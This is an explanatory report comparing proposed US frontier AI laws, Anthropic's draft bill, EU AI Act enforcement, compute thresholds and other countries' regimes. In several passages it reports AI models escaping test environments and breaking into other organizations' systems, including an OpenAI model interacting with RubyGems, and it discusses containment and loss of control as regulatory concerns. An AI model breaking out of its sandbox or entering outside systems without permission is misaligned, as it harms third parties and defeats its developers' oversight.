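The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan is revising, has the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy promise strong government oversight and due process in their outline of the SAFE AI Act, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

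Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill and shared it with members of Congress. *Politico* obtained the draft and published it in October. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, sets out the bill's thresholds, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes how a court would apply them.

Under general American law, a company can challenge a final agency decision in court, and either side can appeal an injunction. In the table, "general law" refers to these rules, which apply unless the statute replaces them.

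| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary | Federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request |
| Grounds | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Developer lacks the approval it needs for release | Model seems unacceptably dangerous; it must also meet federal safety standards | Foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act |
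| Evidence | Preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | Assessment by independent verifiers | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Detailed case from the department, which the judge weighs without deference |
| Appeal | Hearing at the department, then federal court once the order is final | General law | General law | General law |
| Sources | Office of Rep. Trahan | Hashim and colleagues | Hashim and colleagues | Baker Botts, Hashim |

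Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before doing so, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The order lapses within 45 days. To keep the model off for longer, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. That order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

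*Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. A risk can therefore count as imminent even if the disaster itself is months away. The bill sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so the secretary could act on a lower probability when the potential disaster is worse. A court might read these terms more strictly.

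The secretary could also issue a narrow order that blocks only one use of a model, one group of users, or any use without a particular safeguard. Delay does less harm when the order is narrow, so the secretary needs less evidence to justify it. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer can't escape it by renaming the system.

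The procedure offers weaker protection against the secretary. A company's model could be banned for 45 days before any judge considers whether the evidence is good enough, because until then the courts may hear only constitutional claims. The secretary can appoint the hearing officer. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security, who has the technical staff, but can ignore the advice. A court reviewing a final order considers only whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful. If judges decided that models are protected speech, a 45-day ban without a court ruling would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*'s requirements.

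The secretary must send every order to Congress within three days, so Congress would at least know about them. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is plainly meant to prevent a repeat of the June export controls, but it may not succeed. The letter to Anthropic relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future secretary could cite that risk again and argue that the clause doesn't apply.

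Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would need stop orders less often, because developers couldn't release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them to the public. The testing center could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research. A developer could therefore have to slow down long before anyone could prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

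States may also get the power to issue stop orders. On November 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's July text would override new state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, but the list of rules it would override does not include shutdown orders.

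### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge to stop a model, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's list of dangers is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's draft would regulate Anthropic itself, and the company had lost two models because of a government letter four months before the draft leaked. Both facts probably affected what it wrote.

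Anthropic presents the draft as a continuation of its earlier position. A spokesperson told *Politico* that the bill contains "sensible policies" the company had been proposing to legislators since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June the company asked for a government power to block dangerous deployments and opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as its own proposals.

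Hashim argues that the draft may make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. The department would have to build its own case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A defender of the draft could reply that the department already shows that harm when it proves the risk. But because the draft lists only reasons against an order, a judge may well be less willing to grant one.

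The draft would also prevent states from suspending models over catastrophic risks, and the department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

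The president can fire a commerce secretary but not a federal judge, and the officials who stopped Anthropic's models in June never had to prove their case to anyone. Together, these facts make a better argument for involving a judge than the one Anthropic has made publicly. But a judge who has to settle a dispute between experts from scratch may need weeks, while a model can be copied or used in hours.

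Congress could let the secretary stop a model for a week or two without a court order, and require one for any longer stop. The judge could give weight to the department's technical findings but would not have to accept them. A short stop would do relatively little harm if the secretary were wrong, and a company would not have to wait 45 days for an independent decision.

Anthropic has since changed its position. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and would let the government block unsafe ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the outline also includes evaluators with "employee-like access" and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Representative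 Greg Casar, who supports a ban on superintelligence, considers even this inadequate. The outline is much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the leaked draft, so members of Congress might reasonably ask Anthropic which of its two proposals it would support in a vote.

### Fines and market restrictions in the EU

The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model for intentionally or negligently breaking its duties. It can also fine a developer that refuses access for an evaluation, gives misleading information or fails to carry out a corrective measure. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission bears the burden of proof and must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply before it decides.

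Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article sets no such condition for withdrawal, which need only be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still ask why a milder measure was not enough. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

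The EU has no equivalent of the American casualty threshold for these measures. CSIS notes that the EU's risk categories also include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The Commission could therefore act on a danger that would not qualify for an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

Losing access to the European market may worry a developer more than a fine. If the imaginary company with €40 billion in turnover earns a quarter of it in the EU, losing its European customers for three months would cost it €2.5 billion in sales, about twice the maximum fine. But withdrawal from the European market has little effect on a model that the company uses only in California.

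According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed break-ins by their AI agents. The plan is not a finding that either company broke the law, and both may argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests.

A fine, if there is one, will probably take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time. For models now in use, corrective measures and binding commitments are therefore likely to matter more than a fine.

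### Escalating step by step

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base, by persuading the company to comply. If the company resists, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and at the top it revokes the company's license. It moves back down when the company cooperates.

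Companies break rules for different reasons, and Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a strategy that works even when the regulator doesn't know the reason in advance. A company that misunderstood a rule will usually correct itself after a conversation, and punishing it would only make it defensive. One that broke it for profit will exploit a regulator that does nothing but talk. If companies of both kinds know that the regulator can shut them down, most will settle early and the regulator will seldom have to use its strongest powers.

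The AI Office roughly follows this pyramid, starting with informal dialogue and moving on to information requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines. The FRONTIER Act leaves a gap in the middle, because officials would have few options between bad publicity and an emergency order if a developer ignored a verifier's recommendations.

Gradual escalation works poorly for irreversible harm. Suppose a developer protects its model weights badly. Officials write to the company, it promises improvements, and a foreign intelligence service steals the weights while the two sides are discussing a timetable. A later fine would not recover them. The enforcement pyramid depends on the regulator seeing an early breach and having time to respond before a worse one, but with frontier models the first breach it sees may be catastrophic.

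Braithwaite argued that a regulator should start with its mildest response unless it has a strong reason not to, and a risk of mass casualties is surely such a reason. But it would be a mistake to go straight to the harshest sanctions after every frightening incident. The regulator depends on developers to report incidents, and they will report fewer if each report brings a prosecution.

A regulator can avoid much of this conflict by basing penalties on how the company behaves and stop orders on how dangerous the model is. A developer that reports a dangerous model may have to switch it off at once, but it should pay a small fine or none. A developer that hides a minor fault should pay a large fine, though it can keep its model running. Honest companies would still have some reason to fear a stop order, so the law should also make concealment much more expensive than stopping the model.

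The threat of the most severe sanction must also be believable. Once hospitals and banks depend on a model, officials will hesitate to switch it off, and the developer will know that. Orders limited to particular uses are more credible because officials would be more willing to issue them. It would also help to require companies to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, since an order is useless if the company can't carry it out.

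### The case for approval before release

An approval requirement avoids the problem of escalation because the decision comes before any harm occurs. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make developers join a federal evaluation program before their models enter interstate or foreign commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for more examination of models before both internal and public deployment. They wanted mandatory federal standards and independent audits, but did not ask for a license as such.

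The best reason to require approval before release is that it rewards developers for testing their models for dangers. The company has to prove its model is safe, so missing tests delay its own product. If the government had to prove danger instead, a company that never tested for it would leave officials without evidence. Approval also suits models with downloadable weights, because no one can control them after release. And a company would know in advance whose permission it needs, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not know in June.

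But an approval system makes every developer wait, including those whose models are harmless. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice a useful product they delayed. Delays also hurt small companies more than large ones. A president who controls the regulator could ask for favors in return for approval, and a delay is harder to challenge in court than an order with written reasons. If the regulator has too few experts, it will either create a backlog or approve whatever developers submit.

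Supporters of approval before release often cite medicines. A drug company must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and this requirement has produced much evidence that companies would not otherwise have paid for. But a drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and researchers can test it on a sample of the patients who will take it. A frontier model has no single use, and its abilities change when customers connect it to new tools. The worst harms would come from rare users who are trying to cause them, and a trial with a few thousand ordinary users would probably miss those people.

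Clinical trials take years, whereas developers release new AI models every few months, so a model reviewed on the FDA's schedule would often be out of date by the time it was approved. An untested drug in a laboratory is no danger to the public, but an internal AI model may be able to reach the internet, as OpenAI's research model did in July, so a rule that applies only from release can begin too late.

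An earlier stage of drug regulation is a better guide. Before a company first gives a new drug to people, it sends its plans and supporting evidence to the FDA and waits 30 days while officials review them. It can then begin unless the agency has ordered a "clinical hold". The administration's voluntary framework has a similar 30-day period but no similar legal power to impose a hold. Amodei's outline would extend the idea to internal use, with a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before an AI company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors.

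For most frontier models, a waiting period during which the regulator can put a release on hold seems better than full approval. It would catch many of the same dangers without letting a slow or understaffed office block every release. The regulator would need to publish its reasons for each hold and defend them quickly before a judge. Full approval makes more sense where a mistake would be permanent, particularly when a developer wants to publish a model's weights and the developer's own tests can't rule out that the model would help someone build a biological weapon.

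## What the statute fixes and what it leaves to the regulator

A legislature that wants a waiting period before each model release can write its length into the statute or let the regulator choose it. Letting the regulator choose is legislative delegation. The regulator usually knows more about the models than legislators and can change the waiting period in months, while passing a new statute may take years. But the regulator's goals may differ from the legislators', perhaps because its head serves a different president or its staff have grown close to the industry.

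Suppose the right waiting period is either 20 or 60 days, with equal probability, depending on facts that legislators can't know in advance. If they fix it at 40 days, they will always be off by 20. A regulator that knows the facts but prefers periods 10 days shorter than the legislators do would choose 10 or 50 days, and would be off by only 10. If it preferred periods 30 days shorter, it would do worse than the fixed period. Legislators can improve on both a fixed period and full discretion by letting the regulator choose within limits. If the statute sets a minimum of 20 days, the regulator that prefers periods 10 days shorter has to choose 20 when 20 is right and still chooses 50 when 60 is right, so its average error falls to 5 days.

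A statutory minimum protects only against a regulator that is too lenient. *Trump v. Slaughter* lets each new president replace the regulator's head, so American legislators can't know how strict a future regulator will be, and the statute is worth giving a maximum too.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, uses limits of this kind. The regulator would update its safety requirements on a fixed cycle but could never reduce the public's protection from one cycle to the next. The statute would list five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and automated AI research, and the regulator could add to the list but not shorten it. However, it can be hard to tell whether a new requirement is weaker than the old one. If the regulator replaced a long test with a shorter one that it considered more accurate, critics could call this a retreat, and a court would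 struggle to decide who was right.

### One duty, written two ways

Legislators also choose how precisely to word a duty. A rule settles in advance what a company must do, as a speed limit does for drivers. A standard states an aim, such as driving safely, and leaves someone to judge afterwards whether the company met it. (Engineers and AI bills also use "standard" for a detailed technical requirement, which in this sense is closer to a rule.) A duty to protect model weights could take either form:

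- **Rule:** A developer shall encrypt the weights of every covered model, and shall let nobody copy them off its secure network without the approval of two named employees.
- **Standard:** A developer shall take reasonable measures to prevent the theft of model weights.

Suppose an employee copies the weights with only one approval. An inspector can prove from the access records that this broke the rule, but the company can argue that its other precautions were good enough to meet the standard. Now suppose hackers steal the weights through a software flaw that the company had known about for a month. The company followed the rule, so the regulator can punish it only under the standard.

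The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. There are only about five frontier developers, and their methods change every year, which favors standards. But judging what is reasonable takes experts, and a regulator with few of them may do better with rules that an ordinary inspector can check. Many statutes therefore state a standard and let the regulator write rules under it.

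### Who the law covers

Whether the law applies at all is a question that a company has to be able to answer for itself, so most frontier AI laws use a number. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of a model's parameters (its weights) by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data, and multiplies the result by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

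6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than 40% of California's.

The EU's threshold is also less final than California's. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that bring the strictest duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue when it gives notice that its model is an exception, but it has to persuade the Commission.

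American proposals often add a financial test, which exempts universities and small companies. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | House draft, June 2026 | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | At least 10^26 |
| Financial test | None | None for basic duties; annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier ones | Revenue above $50 million even for basic duties | At least $100 million spent on training models in the past year |
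| Who can change the threshold | European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object | State legislature, after yearly official recommendations | Congress, after yearly recommendations from the testing center's director | The regulator, on a fixed cycle |
| Sources | European Commission | AGORA, FPF | FPF | ARI |

The House draft would also let the commerce secretary write rules to carry out the law, but a court would probably not let the secretary use that power to replace a number set in the statute.

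A revenue test misses companies funded by investors rather than sales. Safe Superintelligence, which a co-founder of OpenAI started in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. Under the House draft, such a company could train the most capable model in the world without being a "frontier developer". The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same gap, because it requires both revenue and spending. ARI's test uses only spending, which better indicates what a developer can build and whether it can afford to comply.

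Developers can also deliberately stay below a compute threshold by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by giving a modest model more computing time when it responds. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls such behavior "avoision", which may be technically permissible under the AI Act but can lead to outcomes the Act was meant to prevent.

The threshold goes out of date even if nobody tries to avoid it. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three and a half years a developer could use fewer than 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same level of danger, but raise it as training runs grew to cover only the few leading companies. A legislature that only tells the regulator to keep the number current therefore leaves it an important policy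 choice between these aims. The AI Act requires the Commission's thresholds to "reflect the state of the art", and ARI wants coverage to stay on the frontier. Both suggest following the leaders, which could release a model from oversight just as many more companies become able to build one like it.

Case-by-case designation can fill some of these gaps. The European Commission can place a model below the threshold under the strictest duties, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data and the computing used. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes designation as a complement to the threshold, for models whose abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to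 reconsider.

Designation works only if the regulator knows about the model, and it gives officials a way to single out a company they dislike. That risk is greater in the United States, where the president controls the regulator, but Congress could reduce it by requiring published criteria and written reasons that a court can review. A threshold backed by this kind of designation seems better than either alone. California cannot designate individual models, so a dangerous model trained with just under 10^26 operations stays outside SB 53 until the legislature changes the law.

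### Codes, delegated acts and decrees

The European Commission changes the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which can amend technical parts of a law without new legislation. Chapter XI of the AI Act requires the Commission to consult experts from the member states first. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, then has three months to block the change and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Changing the threshold this way is far faster than amending the Act itself, though a developer could still release one or two new models in the meantime.

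The EU handled the content of safety duties differently, leaving details out of the Act. For example, the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity but doesn't define the word. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) explains that the legislators left such details unfinished on purpose and told the AI Office to organize a code of practice. Nearly a thousand people and organizations took part, and 13 independent experts led the drafting. The code came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months late but three weeks before the duties took effect.

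A company can decline to sign, but it must then show the Commission another adequate way of complying, and it can expect more questions. Twenty-six companies signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The process was quick and drew on knowledge that the legislators lacked. However, nobody voted on the final text, and the public cannot easily tell whether the experts, the companies or the Commission decided a particular point.

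A legislature can also delegate decisions about what a law covers. The EU AI Act itself excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. South Korea's AI Basic Act also excludes AI for defense and national security, but an Enforcement Decree specifies which systems qualify. The president issues the decree after the cabinet has considered it, without a vote in the National Assembly. The government can therefore adjust the exclusion quickly when a new military use appears. It can also exempt more of its own systems, which is a good reason for a legislature to define such exclusions itself.

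### The EU's research exemption

The EU's legislators did not want the AI Act to burden scientists and engineers who were still experimenting, so Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The drafters seem to have assumed that a model under test could do little harm outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests, and in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had done the same to three companies.

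The European Commission says the Act applies anyway. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers of the most advanced models must manage risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the law is enforceable from the testing phase if a developer's loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Four members of the European Parliament disagree and want to close what they call "legislative gaps". One of them is Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

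The Commission has a few arguments in its favor. At least one duty, to notify the Commission about a model that will cross the compute threshold, can begin before release. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a model that breaks into a real company is no longer confined to the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

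A better argument is that the exclusion ends when a company starts using a model itself. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reads the exclusion as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, it might not cover OpenAI's research model if staff were already using the model for ordinary work. OpenAI could reply that it had built the model solely for scientific research, which the Act excludes separately. That claim would be hard to maintain if OpenAI was also using the model to help develop commercial products.

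Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product enters the market. The Commission's reading is therefore most convincing for a model that the developer already sells or later releases, because the duties attached to that product can reasonably cover how the company developed it. For a model meant only for use inside the company, the text seems to favor the developer.

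The Commission is acting on its broader reading. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered, among other things, whether the companies test models in environments the models can't break out of. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. If the Commission fines either company, the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide what the exemption means.

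The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, but only the legislature can change the research exclusion. An amendment to the Act took effect on July 27, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, and did not change the exclusion. The legislature could limit the exclusion by what a model does as well as by its stage of development. For example, the exclusion could end when a model enters an outside computer system without the owner's permission. Ordinary experiments would stay exempt, and the Commission would not have to prove that an escape was a form of market release.

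Some newer American laws start to apply earlier. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that SB 53 counts the computing used to retrain a model and that Illinois explicitly regulates development, though the main disclosure duties still begin with deployment. ARI would define "deployment" to include a company's own use of its model.

### What American courts require

For forty years, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The case began when a federal agency made the owners of herring boats pay for the observers who monitored their fishing. The statute allowed observers but did not specify who would pay for them in that fishery. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.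 If Congress wants AI developers to pay for the officials who supervise them, it should say so in the statute.

*Loper Bright* still lets Congress delegate. The Court accepted that a statute can expressly authorize an agency to define a term, or give it discretion with a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sound reasons. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining the term or saying who should, a court would ultimately decide which models qualify. If the statute instead covered models above 10^26 operations "or another threshold the regulator sets after considering their capabilities", the court would mostly ask whether the regulator had properly considered those capabilities.

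Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions with very large economic and political consequences. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to reject a federal plan to move electricity generation away from coal. A court might read a power to "take appropriate steps to ensure AI safety" as allowing a regulator to require a test, but it would be much less likely to read it as allowing a licensing system for the whole industry.

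Mark and Scher add that the law should specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because the Constitution requires fair procedure before the government takes an entitlement away. A company that is still seeking approval may have a weaker claim to a hearing than one that already has it.

Together, these decisions mean that Congress must specify what the regulator may do to a company, including whether it can block a release or charge fees. Congress can leave tests and thresholds to the regulator, provided it does so expressly. This suits AI fairly well, because the technical details change fastest. Remedies that nobody has thought of yet are harder to provide for. If the regulator later needed to limit how many copies of a model could run at once, and the statute mentioned only the model's release, Congress would probably have to act again.

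### State laws and expiry dates

A federal statute also has to settle how much power the states keep. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that, according to CSIS, created a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

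The June 2026 House draft was narrower. Its three-year bar covered only state laws on developing models, not laws on their use or general laws that also apply to AI. FPF expects the clause would have affected the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois most, but thinks some laws would be hard to classify. A state could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public. But if its law required a company to train the chatbot differently, a court would have to decide whether the state was regulating use or development.

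ARI would let compliance with federal law satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. The House draft would give developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Under the draft, the states would probably have to stop enforcing their shorter deadline, but under ARI's approach developers would still have to meet it. This would prevent a weaker federal law from overriding a stronger state one, though developers would have to track more than one deadline.

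Congress has moved toward ARI's position. The July version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act, like the June draft, would have overridden some state rules. By early December, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main frontier AI bills, including Trahan's revised one, would override stronger state laws.

The three-year limit in the House draft applies only to the restriction on states. If Congress did nothing, the states would get their powers back and the federal duties would continue. Companies that wanted a single national rule would have to persuade Congress to renew the restriction. ARI's blueprint would instead end the entire federal system after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The Government Accountability Office would review each part of the system beforehand.

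An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a law they wrote with little experience, which is valuable in a field that changes this fast. But after nine years, opponents of regulation would only have to block renewal, and experts might start leaving the regulator well before then. The EU chose the opposite default for the Commission's power to update thresholds, which renews automatically every five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting specific duties expire while keeping the regulator's staff and its right to information, so that legislators have current evidence when they decide whether to renew the duties.

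### Radical optionality

Bullock (2026) and Christoph Winter, both of the Institute for Law & AI, would apply a similar division from the start. Under their approach, which they call "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy restrictions for now but build the means to regulate very advanced AI competently if it arrives.

Bullock and Winter start from the premise that nobody knows when such systems will appear or how dangerous they will be. Strict rules imposed now could needlessly hold back useful technology, but a government that waits until the danger is clear may have neither the information nor the people to deal with it. They think some measures improve safety without slowing innovation much, and they recommend whistleblower protection, reporting duties, better hiring and secure ways for governments to share what they learn. They also oppose broad, early limits on state laws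 because such limits would remove options.

Bullock concedes that libertarians may worry that a government given these tools will use them where they aren't needed. The concern is reasonable, particularly after the administration used export law against Anthropic in June. But most of the measures give the government information rather than power over releases, and officials acted in June without any new statute. Better information would at least have made their decision easier to check.

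People who think AI is already too dangerous object that the approach does too little. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and Soares reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea. Bullock accepts that people confident in the benefits of strict regulation will want more, but argues that his approach would still improve on the status quo. That is true only if the approach doesn't become a reason to delay stricter rules. A government could spend years collecting reports and hiring experts without ever deciding that it was time to use them.

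One reader of Bullock's essay argued that deciding when to use the option is harder than creating it. If Congress has to pass a new law to use it, the option may be of little use, because legislation is slow. Congress could instead enact stricter duties now and have them take effect only if a specified condition is met. For example, an approval requirement might take effect once the regulator published a finding that a model could carry out a major cyberattack without human help. The regulator would decide whether the evidence met the condition, and a court could review the finding, but Congress would already have chosen the condition and its consequences.

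UK AISI's recent results show how hard it is to choose such a test in advance. A model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network in April 2026. By December, two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. A trigger that legislators considered remote when drafting the law could be out of date before they voted on it.

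## How other countries have chosen

UK AISI showed that two OpenAI models beat its hardest test network, but no British law lets it act on a result like that. Many other governments have less testing skill and no more legal power, and the companies they would want to regulate are nearly all in the United States or China. The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan have each responded differently. China, which has advanced developers of its own, regulates them mainly through its internet authority.

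### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. By outside estimates, no company based in any of the twenty had trained a model above California's threshold by July 30, 2026. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites and found 101 relevant laws, bills, strategies and guidance documents. They divided these into provisions, usually one per section, and recorded who each provision applied to, what it required and what legal force it had. A language model suggested many of the entries, and a researcher checked those against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

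The researchers covered four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning particular uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If they searched fully and found nothing on a subject, they recorded that too, so readers can tell a country without a rule from one that nobody checked.

Of the 382 provisions found, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. The percentage is only a rough guide, because a government can lower it by publishing more guidance without repealing any law. It also doesn't show whom the law binds. In the United Kingdom, 12 of 44 provisions (27%) are binding, which is above average, but all 12 are in two laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

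The study also lists 144 public bodies with a role in this field. Nearly four in five existed before they began working on AI. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, including UK AISI, are institutes with no enforcement powers. Governments created or proposed 31 of the bodies specifically for AI, and four of those 31 have or would have enforcement powers: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and one in Kenya that exists only in a bill.

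Relying on existing regulators is understandable. A financial regulator, for example, already knows the banks and can issue guidance on AI without waiting for the legislature, and a bank that ignores the guidance can expect questions at its next inspection. But the regulator's reporting rules were written before AI. If a bank's AI model fails without exposing personal data, interrupting a service or producing a suspicious payment, the bank may not have to report the failure.

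Schwab and colleagues distinguish six legal structures.

| Legal structure | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One main statute | A national AI law, with detailed rules made under it | South Korea |
| Inherited law | EU law applies directly, and the country adds guidance and strategy | France, Germany |
| Many smaller instruments | Guidance and sector laws, with no general AI law | United Kingdom, Australia |
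| Announced law | A national strategy is in place while a bill waits | Kenya, and partly Brazil |
| Binding law by sector | Laws cover particular fields, and guidance covers AI in general | Taiwan, United Arab Emirates |
| Proposal only | A single bill, with nothing in force | Chile, Nigeria |

Some countries are hard to classify. Japan has detailed guidance but no binding law aimed at general-purpose AI. Switzerland has one relevant instrument and, according to an expert who reviewed the findings, relies on the reach of the EU's AI Act. South Africa had no relevant instrument after it withdrew its draft policy in April 2026.

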